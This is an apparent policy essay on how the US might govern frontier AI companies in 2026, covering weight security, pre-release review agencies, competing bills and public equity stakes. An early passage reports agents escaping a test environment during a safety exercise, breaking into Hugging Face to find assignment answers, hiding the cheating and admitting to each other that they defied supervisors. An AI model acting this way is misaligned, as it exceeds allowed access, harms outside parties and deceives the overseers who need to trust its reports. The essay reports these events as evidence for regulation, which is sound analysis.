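The argument about dangerous products applies equally to a company that gives the Pentagon everything it asks for. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and one with enough information about biology might help someone make a weapon. If the makers cannot reliably prevent such misuse, or cannot keep the model under control, the harm falls on people who never chose to use it, whether the owner is patriotic, foreign or the state.

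AI companies accept much of this argument. OpenAI's safety framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks.

Until July 2026, the worry about control rested largely on forecasts and laboratory experiments. That month, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that more than a thousand agents had left their test environment during a safety exercise and were looking for answers to their assignment. They tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged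 to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions.

Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had left a test environment and entered other systems. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Meta has acknowledged such lapses too.

These incidents are good evidence that the leading companies could not always contain their own agents, but much weaker evidence about whether a future model could do catastrophic damage. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to complete a task that people had set them, not to seize power, and the companies' own test designs were partly at fault. But Hugging Face had no part in the exercise, and one would expect a company to take the most care during a safety exercise.

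*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that White House officials were working with the companies on secret safety measures, and that members of Congress had attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted far stronger measures. On 3 September 2026, they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress had not passed by early December. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, sets out a permanent ban and a temporary pause.

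The permanent ban covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government. The pause would stop advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. The agency would then monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

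The first definition is a problem for the bill because, read literally, it could cover models that companies already sell, which match skilled people at a wide range of work. The second sets a much higher bar, but it would be hard to test for safely. A regulator would need a clearer threshold than either. Still, the bill closely follows the logic of the product argument, since it applies to any developer regardless of loyalty.

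On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Suing under a Californian law against unfair competition, they allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with these dangers. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks.

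A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress. But a judge who granted the request would be deciding the future of an industry under a general business law, without the help of the expert agency that Sanders and Casar want to create. A court could more easily order a company to fix a particular practice, such as the way it isolates its tests.

### Whether the warnings are hype

The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' own statements to make their case. Swenson recalls that Amodei put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at one in four, and that Elon Musk spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction". Critics answer that people who sell AI have reasons to make it sound powerful.

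*Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported one specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were pure hype, and described the company as presenting itself as the only one people could trust. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, gives a more detailed explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), an Associated Press story. He thinks calls for caution help the leading companies attract investors ahead of their share listings and make them look like the safest bet to chipmakers and cloud providers. This leaves smaller competitors with less money and computing power, a result he calls "a wall or a moat".

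Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a different complaint in the same story. She says that talk of human extinction draws attention away from existing dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. This criticism of priorities would hold even if the warnings about extinction were accurate.

Defenders of the warnings can point out that many come from people with little to gain by exaggerating. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) describes a week in September when current and former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accused their companies of recklessness. The best known was Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and called for a pause when he resigned. He left just before a share listing, so he is unlikely to have been trying to promote it.

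The chief executives have also said things that would be out of place in a sales pitch. Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI favoured an industry-wide slowdown, and that he would have no problem telling investors that safety had cost them money. Amodei also called for a coordinated slowdown, and promised to have independent evaluators permanently on site at Anthropic.

This doesn't fully answer Rolfes. If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, they could keep their positions while spending less on the race, and Amodei said that some forms of coordination would need an exemption from antitrust law. A slowdown could both make the public safer and protect the leaders from competition.

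Public Citizen distrusts the AI companies and also fears their products. These views are compatible, because a company can be self-interested in how it talks about a real danger. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of others signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused the signatories of fighting safeguards while calling for public investment.

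A reader may reasonably discount an executive's estimate of one in four, because it is a forecast rather than a measurement. The break-in at Hugging Face needs no such discount, because it actually happened, to another company, and embarrassed the company responsible. Suspicion that AI companies are serving their own interests is a better argument against letting them write the rules than against having rules at all.

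### A company that cannot keep its secrets

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored as computer files, and copying them takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train them. A thief with a copy could run the model, retrain it for other purposes and ignore all of the original company's rules. On this argument, a frontier AI company endangers its country by building a model that a rival wants and failing to guard the weights.

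A CSET post, apparently from 2025, describes the most advanced American models as vulnerable to theft by the Chinese Communist Party, which could quickly adapt them to its own ends. Other governments, criminals and terrorist groups also threaten the companies' systems. A company cannot simply lock the weights away, because huge numbers of people it has no reason to trust are constantly using the models. Even developing the option of securing some weights against government hackers could take years.

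Defences against outside hackers do little to stop an employee who has permission to handle the weights, so a company also has to limit how many people have access and watch for unusual copying. Fear of insiders can easily turn into suspicion of foreign staff, which makes recruitment harder.

CSET describes no successful theft of a frontier model, so its case depends on how capable the likely thieves are and how valuable the weights are. That value varies. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, and if a rival is only a few months behind, stolen weights will not stay valuable for long, though knowledge of how the company trained them might.

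The natural objection is that the government should protect a company in this position, since it is the likely victim of a crime. CSET agrees. It wants the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to look for ways to make the highest levels of security achievable for the companies. Agencies could share warnings about hackers and their own experience of running secure facilities. When intelligence is too sensitive to share, they could still share security practices based on it. The government could also fund research into safer ways to give customers access to a model without exposing its weights.

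Punishing the company could hinder this work, since people share sensitive information less freely with an organisation that their government has called hostile. But the district court found that Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos and stayed in frequent touch with them after the designation.

But help alone may not be enough. If a rival government steals a model, the company loses some business, while the country loses part of its military and economic advantage. A company that considers only its own losses will probably spend too little on security. Governments therefore have a reason to make security standards compulsory, or to make public support conditional on them. Either measure would restrict the company to protect its technology, and the company could still sell to the government.

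### Remedies that pull in different directions

Someone who accepts all three arguments still has to decide which danger a given measure is for.

| Measure | Against an unreliable supplier | Against a dangerous product | Against theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop buying from one company | Works once a replacement is ready | Does little, because other customers keep using the model | Does nothing, and may hinder cooperation |
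| Test models before release | Can reveal refusals that matter to the military | Can catch dangerous abilities before the public has access | Does little, because thieves can strike before release |
| Pause development | Leaves the armed forces with older models | Works if other countries' developers also stop | Creates no new weights to steal, but leaves the old ones exposed |
| Help with security, and require it | Does nothing | Keeps models away from thieves who would remove their safeguards | Addresses the danger directly |

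The sharpest conflict is over the limits companies build into their models. The appeals court treated Claude's trained refusals as part of the risk, while people who fear dangerous products generally want more refusals, at least for the public. A company could reconcile these positions by giving vetted military users a less restricted version, though that version would be especially attractive to steal. Anthropic took this approach to some extent with Claude Gov, its model for national security customers.

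Openness causes a similar conflict. Outside evaluators can find dangers that a company has missed or played down, but every additional person with deep access adds to the risk of a leak. CSET thinks newer privacy techniques can ease this conflict by letting researchers examine a model without compromising its security.

The remedies should also end at different times. The government lifted its June restriction on foreign access to two Anthropic models after the company added safeguards, according to a video published with Crilly's article. A restriction on a dangerous product should work this way, because there is less reason for it once the maker has fixed the fault. Hegseth's February announcement gave Anthropic no similar way to get his decision reversed. He wrote that the decision was final and that the company's relationship with the armed forces had been "permanently altered", although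 Michael was still exchanging draft contract terms with Amodei five days later.

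## The case for the same rules for every AI company

In 2026 the US government's harshest measures against AI companies each targeted a single company. Supporters of common rules instead want officials to decide what a developer must do before releasing a powerful model, publish that standard, and apply it to whoever builds the next one. They think a state should neither favour some companies nor blacklist others. A useful test is whether officials would have made the same decision about the same model if a different company had built it.

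Common rules can burden some companies more than others. A rule for the most capable models might bind only five or six companies at first, but it is still a common rule if it also covers any newcomer that builds such a model.

Officials could apply the same thinking to support, offering federal land or export finance to any company that meets stated terms. They could still choose suppliers, since buying from one company is not a judgement on the others. Hegseth's order that every Pentagon AI contract allow "any lawful use" was a common rule, whatever its merits. A company that refused the term would lose only the contract, but the Pentagon would still worry about Claude in its contractors' products. Most proposals for common rules leave that problem largely unsolved because they concern dangerous models rather than unreliable suppliers.

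### The June 2026 executive order

The nearest thing to a common federal rule is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which names no company. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", or broadly, how good they are at hacking. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models are above a certain threshold and therefore count as "covered frontier models".

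The order's threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability, so it does not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that its developer struggles to control, unless that model is also good at breaking into computers.

The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer may also work with officials to choose these partners, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), like some other accounts, counts the 30 days back from public release, which can come later. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*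 (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

The order leaves open what happens if the government finds a problem. It gives no agency new power to delay a release, and one clause rules out using the order to create a mandatory licence. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models on their own terms.

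The review has been less voluntary than the order's text suggests. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, it agreed to the government's request to start with a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had then given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had in effect waited for a licence, although the order says it does not require one. The order also contains no criteria for approval, so a competitor could not have used it to learn how to get approval sooner.

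The White House has since gone further. In October it unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline applies to the whole industry, but Congress has not voted on it, and a president can usually drop such a policy as quickly as he adopted it.

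Some senators had already asked for something more durable. They told the administration in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, that a rigorous and predictable review needs a statute so that companies and their customers can know the rules.

### Rasser's review agency

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) described in some detail what such a statute might contain. He works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, and was responding to the June restriction that took two Anthropic models offline for 18 days. He wants the same process to apply to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Amazon, Meta and any other company whose models raise similar questions.

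Rasser distinguishes judging a model from having the power to act on the judgement. If Congress created only an evaluator, officials would still have to use export controls and other tools that lawmakers designed for something else, and if it created only the power, officials could act on claims that nobody had checked. Rasser also argues that if courts extend the major questions doctrine to AI, only a system that Congress has clearly authorised will last. Under that doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against the administration's emergency tariffs.

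The new agency would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Before each release it would have 30 days to review the model, get outside experts to validate the results, and publish or file written findings. If someone reported an acute danger, it would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. It would then have to obtain independent validation and issue a full written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, courts could review its decisions, and an order would lapse if officials missed a deadline.

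The agency would also have more choices than approving a model or pulling it:

| What the agency finds | What it could require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditional release, narrower access and better logging |
| A high-risk capability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and fixes |
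| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

This ladder improves on an all-or-nothing decision, but much depends on who defines its terms. A developer and an agency will often disagree about how dangerous a capability is, so one could place a jailbreak that unlocks it in the first row and the other could place it in the third.

The agency would need far more money than CAISI has. Rasser reports that CAISI has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimates that a properly equipped version would cost about $84 million a year. The companies spend far more than that, and to compete with them for researchers, the agency would also need freedom to pay more than normal government salaries.

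Rasser would then ask allies to recognise the American reviews, so that companies would not have to repeat similar tests in every country. He would start with the ten governments in CAISI's international measurement network and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. He would seek common test standards next, and common export controls much later. Allies might join because they already use American models and mostly lack the access, computing power and security-cleared staff to examine them.

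He admits that allies are hedging against the United States because its export decisions have become unpredictable. A review agency would reassure them only if it also limited those decisions. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* would set such a limit by having Congress hold export orders to the same standards as the rest of its AI rules. Otherwise, an export order could pull a model from foreign markets a week after it passed review.

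### The proposals before Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

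Two companies have offered their own versions. OpenAI published a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the same day as Trump's order. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) and *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describe the bill's terms.

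| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can block a release | On what showing | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government | The model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | None in advance, because every release needs approval | Stronger ones survive |
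| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous, judged with government safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | A federal court, at the department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to over 50 people | Federal law overrides state frontier laws |
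| OpenAI's framework | CAISI, plus assessors that it certifies | Nobody | None, because the developer decides | Federal law overrides state laws on the same risks |

The most important difference between the proposals is what happens when nobody is sure whether a model is safe to launch. Under MONITOR, the company waits until the regulator is satisfied. Under FRONTIER and SAFE, the government has to step in, though SAFE gives it standards to cite. Under Anthropic's draft, the government has to step in and then convince a judge. OpenAI would require the developer to publish the evaluation's findings and explain how it responded, and would rely on publicity and legal liability to discourage a reckless launch.

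SAFE is the broadest of the three bills. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before public release. A check just before launch would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, which they did during a test. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months.

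Proposals in Congress on state AI laws have changed within six months. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI rules for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their July version of FRONTIER kept a single national standard. A Senate draft would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the December bills would displace stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's new version.

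As long as the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply equally to every developer, the dispute is more about cost and which government decides than about favouritism.

#### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Hashim objects most strongly to the court procedure. The judge would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Calvin thinks the draft could make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law.

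Anthropic called the draft "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim himself says the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment are better than FRONTIER's.

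There is a case for having a neutral judge decide before an order takes effect. Anthropic had spent most of the year fighting government orders in court, and other companies could have the same problem under another administration. But a judge can protect a company from arbitrary treatment without such a high threshold or such a lopsided list of harms. Rasser's plan would also let courts review an order, after a temporary order had already limited the danger.

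#### OpenAI's framework and a close reading of it

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviewed each provision of OpenAI's framework and found that much of what the government would need to make it work does not exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure a model's progress towards improving itself, or the risk that its developer loses control of it. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop those measurements with the companies it is supposed to measure. The framework also never defines "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term.

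Khan worries that Congress could override state laws with a single vote, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests that would replace them. In the meantime, companies would be subject to neither. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal tests are ready.

OpenAI would also let a company release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. This protects companies from a slow agency, but a government could then weaken the whole system just by underfunding CAISI. Khan suggests that with about five frontier companies to examine, government staff might do the work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

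### Capture and political pressure

A regulator can come to serve the companies it regulates, which economists call capture, or the politicians who appoint its leaders. Either would defeat the purpose of common rules, because officials could enforce them strictly against one company and leniently against another.

Rasser answers that the existing system is already captured. The June restriction reportedly followed a private warning from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury secretary, and no independent body checked it first. Rasser concludes that any statutory agency would carry "strictly less" risk, but this is overstated. A permanent agency would judge every major release rather than an occasional emergency, so a company would gain much more by influencing it. Executives could also still lobby cabinet secretaries privately.

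His safeguards are more persuasive than his comparison. Leaders would serve staggered, fixed terms, so no president could easily replace them all at once. Staff would have to wait before taking jobs in the industry. Congress would fund the agency instead of having it rely on company fees, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, would examine its work. The law would expire unless Congress renewed it. Officials would have to publish unclassified findings, which would help outsiders notice if two similar models received different treatment.

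Critics say that CAISI is too politicised to be a regulator, since the commerce secretary can dismiss its director at will and its remit has changed with the administration. Rasser agrees with them about the present CAISI and sees this as a reason to make it legally independent. That independence would mean little if a president could dismiss its leaders before their terms ended.

One of Rasser's safeguards could backfire. He wants several accredited evaluators to compete so that none becomes too close to the agency or the companies. But Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes on Anthropic's draft, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Competition will hurt if evaluators only need to please a paying client, so the safeguard depends on a strict regulator whom they need to impress.

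The July version of FRONTIER moved partway towards the stricter arrangement. It would have required the Commerce Department to license the verification organisations, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the GAO would have reported every year on whether the auditors remained independent. SAFE avoids paid auditors by using government staff, but staff who work inside a company for years may come to share its views, so they would need rotation and cooling-off rules too.

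### Delay, cost and foreign rivals

Thirty days is a long review for an industry that releases models every few months, and 72 hours is very short for an emergency check. Rasser replies that companies already test their models before release, so most of the review could happen alongside that work. In an emergency, the agency would check one specific claim against results it already had. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, which suggests that the ordinary reviews are feasible. An emergency check would be much harder if the claim involved an ability nobody had tested before.

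In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) predicted that mandatory vetting would add little security while harming innovation and competition. He wrote in May, before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments. Those incidents strengthen the case for some outside checks, but they don't weaken his point about competition, because a company with thousands of employees can absorb the cost of an audit more easily than a start-up can.

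Supporters of FRONTIER answer that the bill's duties depend on a developer's size. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the July version, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This protects small companies while they stay small, but Khan objects that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's framework would work as a "tollbooth" for a start-up trying to reach the frontier. If the government paid for a newcomer's first evaluation, the cost to the company would be lower, though it would still have to prepare for the evaluation.

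Rules are harder to enforce on foreign developers. An American regulator can set conditions for companies that sell in the United States, but not for a Chinese company that trains a model for the Chinese market. The regulator also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Strict rules could therefore slow American companies while a foreign rival catches up, even though the rules treat every company equally.

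Rasser thinks a predictable review would do less damage than sudden shutdowns because customers can plan around a known delay. He also hopes an American certificate would attract foreign buyers, much as FedRAMP, the federal security approval for cloud services, helped cloud companies sell to government agencies. The comparison is imperfect because FedRAMP serves the agencies of one government, and a foreign ministry may prefer its own tests or a cheaper Chinese model.

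OpenAI's framework would give the United States some leverage by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. A foreign developer that wanted those agencies as customers would have to submit its model, just as an American one would. A developer with no interest in American customers would not have this reason to cooperate, and limiting its progress would take agreements between governments or controls on the chips it needs.

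## The case for public ownership or state control

Supporters of public ownership or state control see private control of the companies as the real problem, and common rules would leave it in place. They argue that if AI can decide wars, replace much of the workforce or escape from its makers, the people who run it should answer to voters. A government that ran the companies would also not have to choose between promoting them and treating them as threats, because it could order them to expand one kind of work and stop another.

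Public ownership or state control works only if the control is thorough. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would still have to decide whether to buy the company's models and when to hold one back. Even if it owned the whole company, its officials would disagree, with some wanting a more powerful model and others fearing it.

Supporters also disagree about what the control is for. Bernie Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down and to share in the profits. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) want the United States to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every task) before China does.

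### What the Defense Production Act allows

State control can range from reporting requirements to a complete takeover. The Defense Production Act of 1950 supports the milder forms much better than the stronger ones.

| Form of control | What the government gains | What the act allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Knowledge of what companies are building | The president can demand information about industries that matter for defence |
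| Priority access | Its orders come before those of other customers | The president can make companies accept defence orders and fill them first, and can allocate materials, services and facilities |
| Equity stake | A share of the company's value, and sometimes votes | Loans, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production, but no power to demand shares |
| Full takeover | Ownership and management | Nothing today; the original act allowed the government to requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953 |

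President Biden used the reporting power in 2023, when his executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The Commerce Department began writing permanent reporting rules, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rules took effect.

The priority power is stronger, but under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if the company doesn't supply the item. An AI company that prohibits certain uses for all its customers could argue that the prohibition is one of its regular terms. It could also argue that a version of its model without safeguards is a product it doesn't sell. These arguments went untested in February 2026, when Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic but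 designated it a supply chain risk instead.

Allocation might give the government more leverage, because a company cannot train a frontier model without chips and data centres. But the president would have to find that chips were scarce and essential to national defence before controlling the civilian market for them in general.

A takeover would need a new law. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate the owners. In June 2026 private investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion and Anthropic at more than $900 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026). Buying both at those prices would have cost roughly as much as Congress appropriates in all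 its annual spending bills.

### Soft nationalization

A government can gain much of this control without buying anything. The Cairo Review expects "soft nationalization", in which state control grows while the company stays privately owned, and describes three stages of it.

At the first level of state control, the government monitors the companies through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and security requirements. At the second, companies need its permission for some activities, such as the largest training runs, the release of model weights or the sale of risky hacking and biology capabilities. At the third, the companies become part of the security state. They develop some models in secret and depend on defence contracts, while officials direct part of their computing capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these measures fail to satisfy the government,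 or after a crisis.

The United States has not taken these steps in order. By mid-2026 Anthropic already had engineers working inside the NSA, a third-stage measure, while the government's early access to new models, a first-stage measure, was still formally voluntary. The stages are therefore more useful as a list of powers a government might acquire than as a timetable.

The Cairo Review names four events that could push Washington to the third stage or beyond:

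- **A dangerous model.** A model passes a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, independent research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer says a general release would be unsafe.
- **Loss of visibility.** Officials learn too late about a major training run or a jump in ability, or cannot evaluate it for themselves.
- **Military dependence.** Frontier models become central to cyber operations, targeting or logistics, so the state demands guaranteed access and the right to overrule the company.
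- **A geopolitical shock.** China makes a breakthrough, for example, or a rival combines frontier models with its armed forces in a way that threatens the American advantage.

The first trigger had arguably occurred by the spring of 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected technology companies and organisations that maintain critical software. The NSA's use of Mythos was an early sign of the third. The US government responded with the voluntary review in the June order, so a trigger may lead to only a small step towards state control.

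A takeover would also raise difficult questions about pay, liability, patents and competition law, because the companies' business involves cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. The Cairo Review therefore argues that a special regime like the one for defence contractors is more likely, in which the companies would stay privately owned but be subject to security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis. It takes seriously a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization", but interprets it as a sign of contingency planning.

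If such a regime can give the government the access and oversight it wants, the security case for owning shares is weak. The 2026 proposals for public shares relied mostly on a different argument, that the public should get some of the money.

### Trump, OpenAI and Sanders on public shares

On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that a public stake in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" and would make Americans rich, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He added that people would like AI better if they benefited from it. Altman had been promoting the idea to the administration for about a year. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) explains that the companies would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund", which OpenAI had proposed in April. Industry sources guess that the companies would donate 1 to 5%. The fund could pay dividends to citizens, much as Alaska shares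 its oil money with residents.

In early July, news emerged that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake and hoped other AI companies would do the same, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), which called the talks very preliminary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of taking part.

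Sanders wants ten times as much and would make it compulsory. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business. A seven-member commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that it thought would hurt the public. Altman met Sanders in June and "was not enthusiastic", Sanders told NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*.

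*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that the fund could initially pay out 5% a year, or just over $1,000 per American. It's hard to see where that money, about $350 billion a year, would come from. The fund could not sell its shares, so it would depend on company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. Because the fund would own half the shares and dividends go to all shareholders alike, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion to give the fund $350 billion.

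| | Share | How the government gets it | What has become of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's idea | Not stated | Companies donate shares | Still under consideration on 1 November 2026 |
| OpenAI's reported idea | 5% | OpenAI donates shares, ideally with its rivals | No public agreement by early December |
| Sanders's bill | 50% | A one-time tax payable in shares | Not law by early December, with poor prospects in a Republican Congress |
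| Intel stake | 9.9% | A deal under the CHIPS Act, the law that subsidises American chipmaking | In place since August 2025; Intel's share price had risen nearly 400% by July 2026 |

*AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) gives the November date. According to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026), neither Trump nor Sanders had a clear legal route to a public stake in June, and Axios thought a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress.

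Supporters most often cite the US government's stake in Intel, which has done very well financially, though chip shares in general rose over the same period. The example is less informative about state control, because the government owns a tenth of the company but took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel also accepted the deal in exchange for federal money, while the leading AI companies can raise capital without Washington's help.

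### A regulator with shares

OpenAI's 5% idea became public while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour.

A stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in how it regulates the company, whatever OpenAI intended. At the June valuation, 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.5 billion. If holding back a model cut the company's value by a tenth, that stake would lose more than $4 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government would have a reason to want the companies to grow.

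Supporters can reply that equal stakes in every leading company would remove the temptation to favour one of them. That is true, but the government would still gain by protecting those companies from newcomers in which it had no stake. Supporters can also reply that the government already takes a share of every company's profits through corporate tax, so a small stake would add little to an existing conflict of interest.

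Another argument against the proposal is that if the aim is to share the money, Congress could tax AI companies more heavily without becoming a shareholder. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, prefers this, and Amodei has suggested taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains to pay for income support. One advantage of shares is that they can rise in value before a company makes any profit. But the fund can spend that gain only by selling shares, which Sanders's bill forbids.

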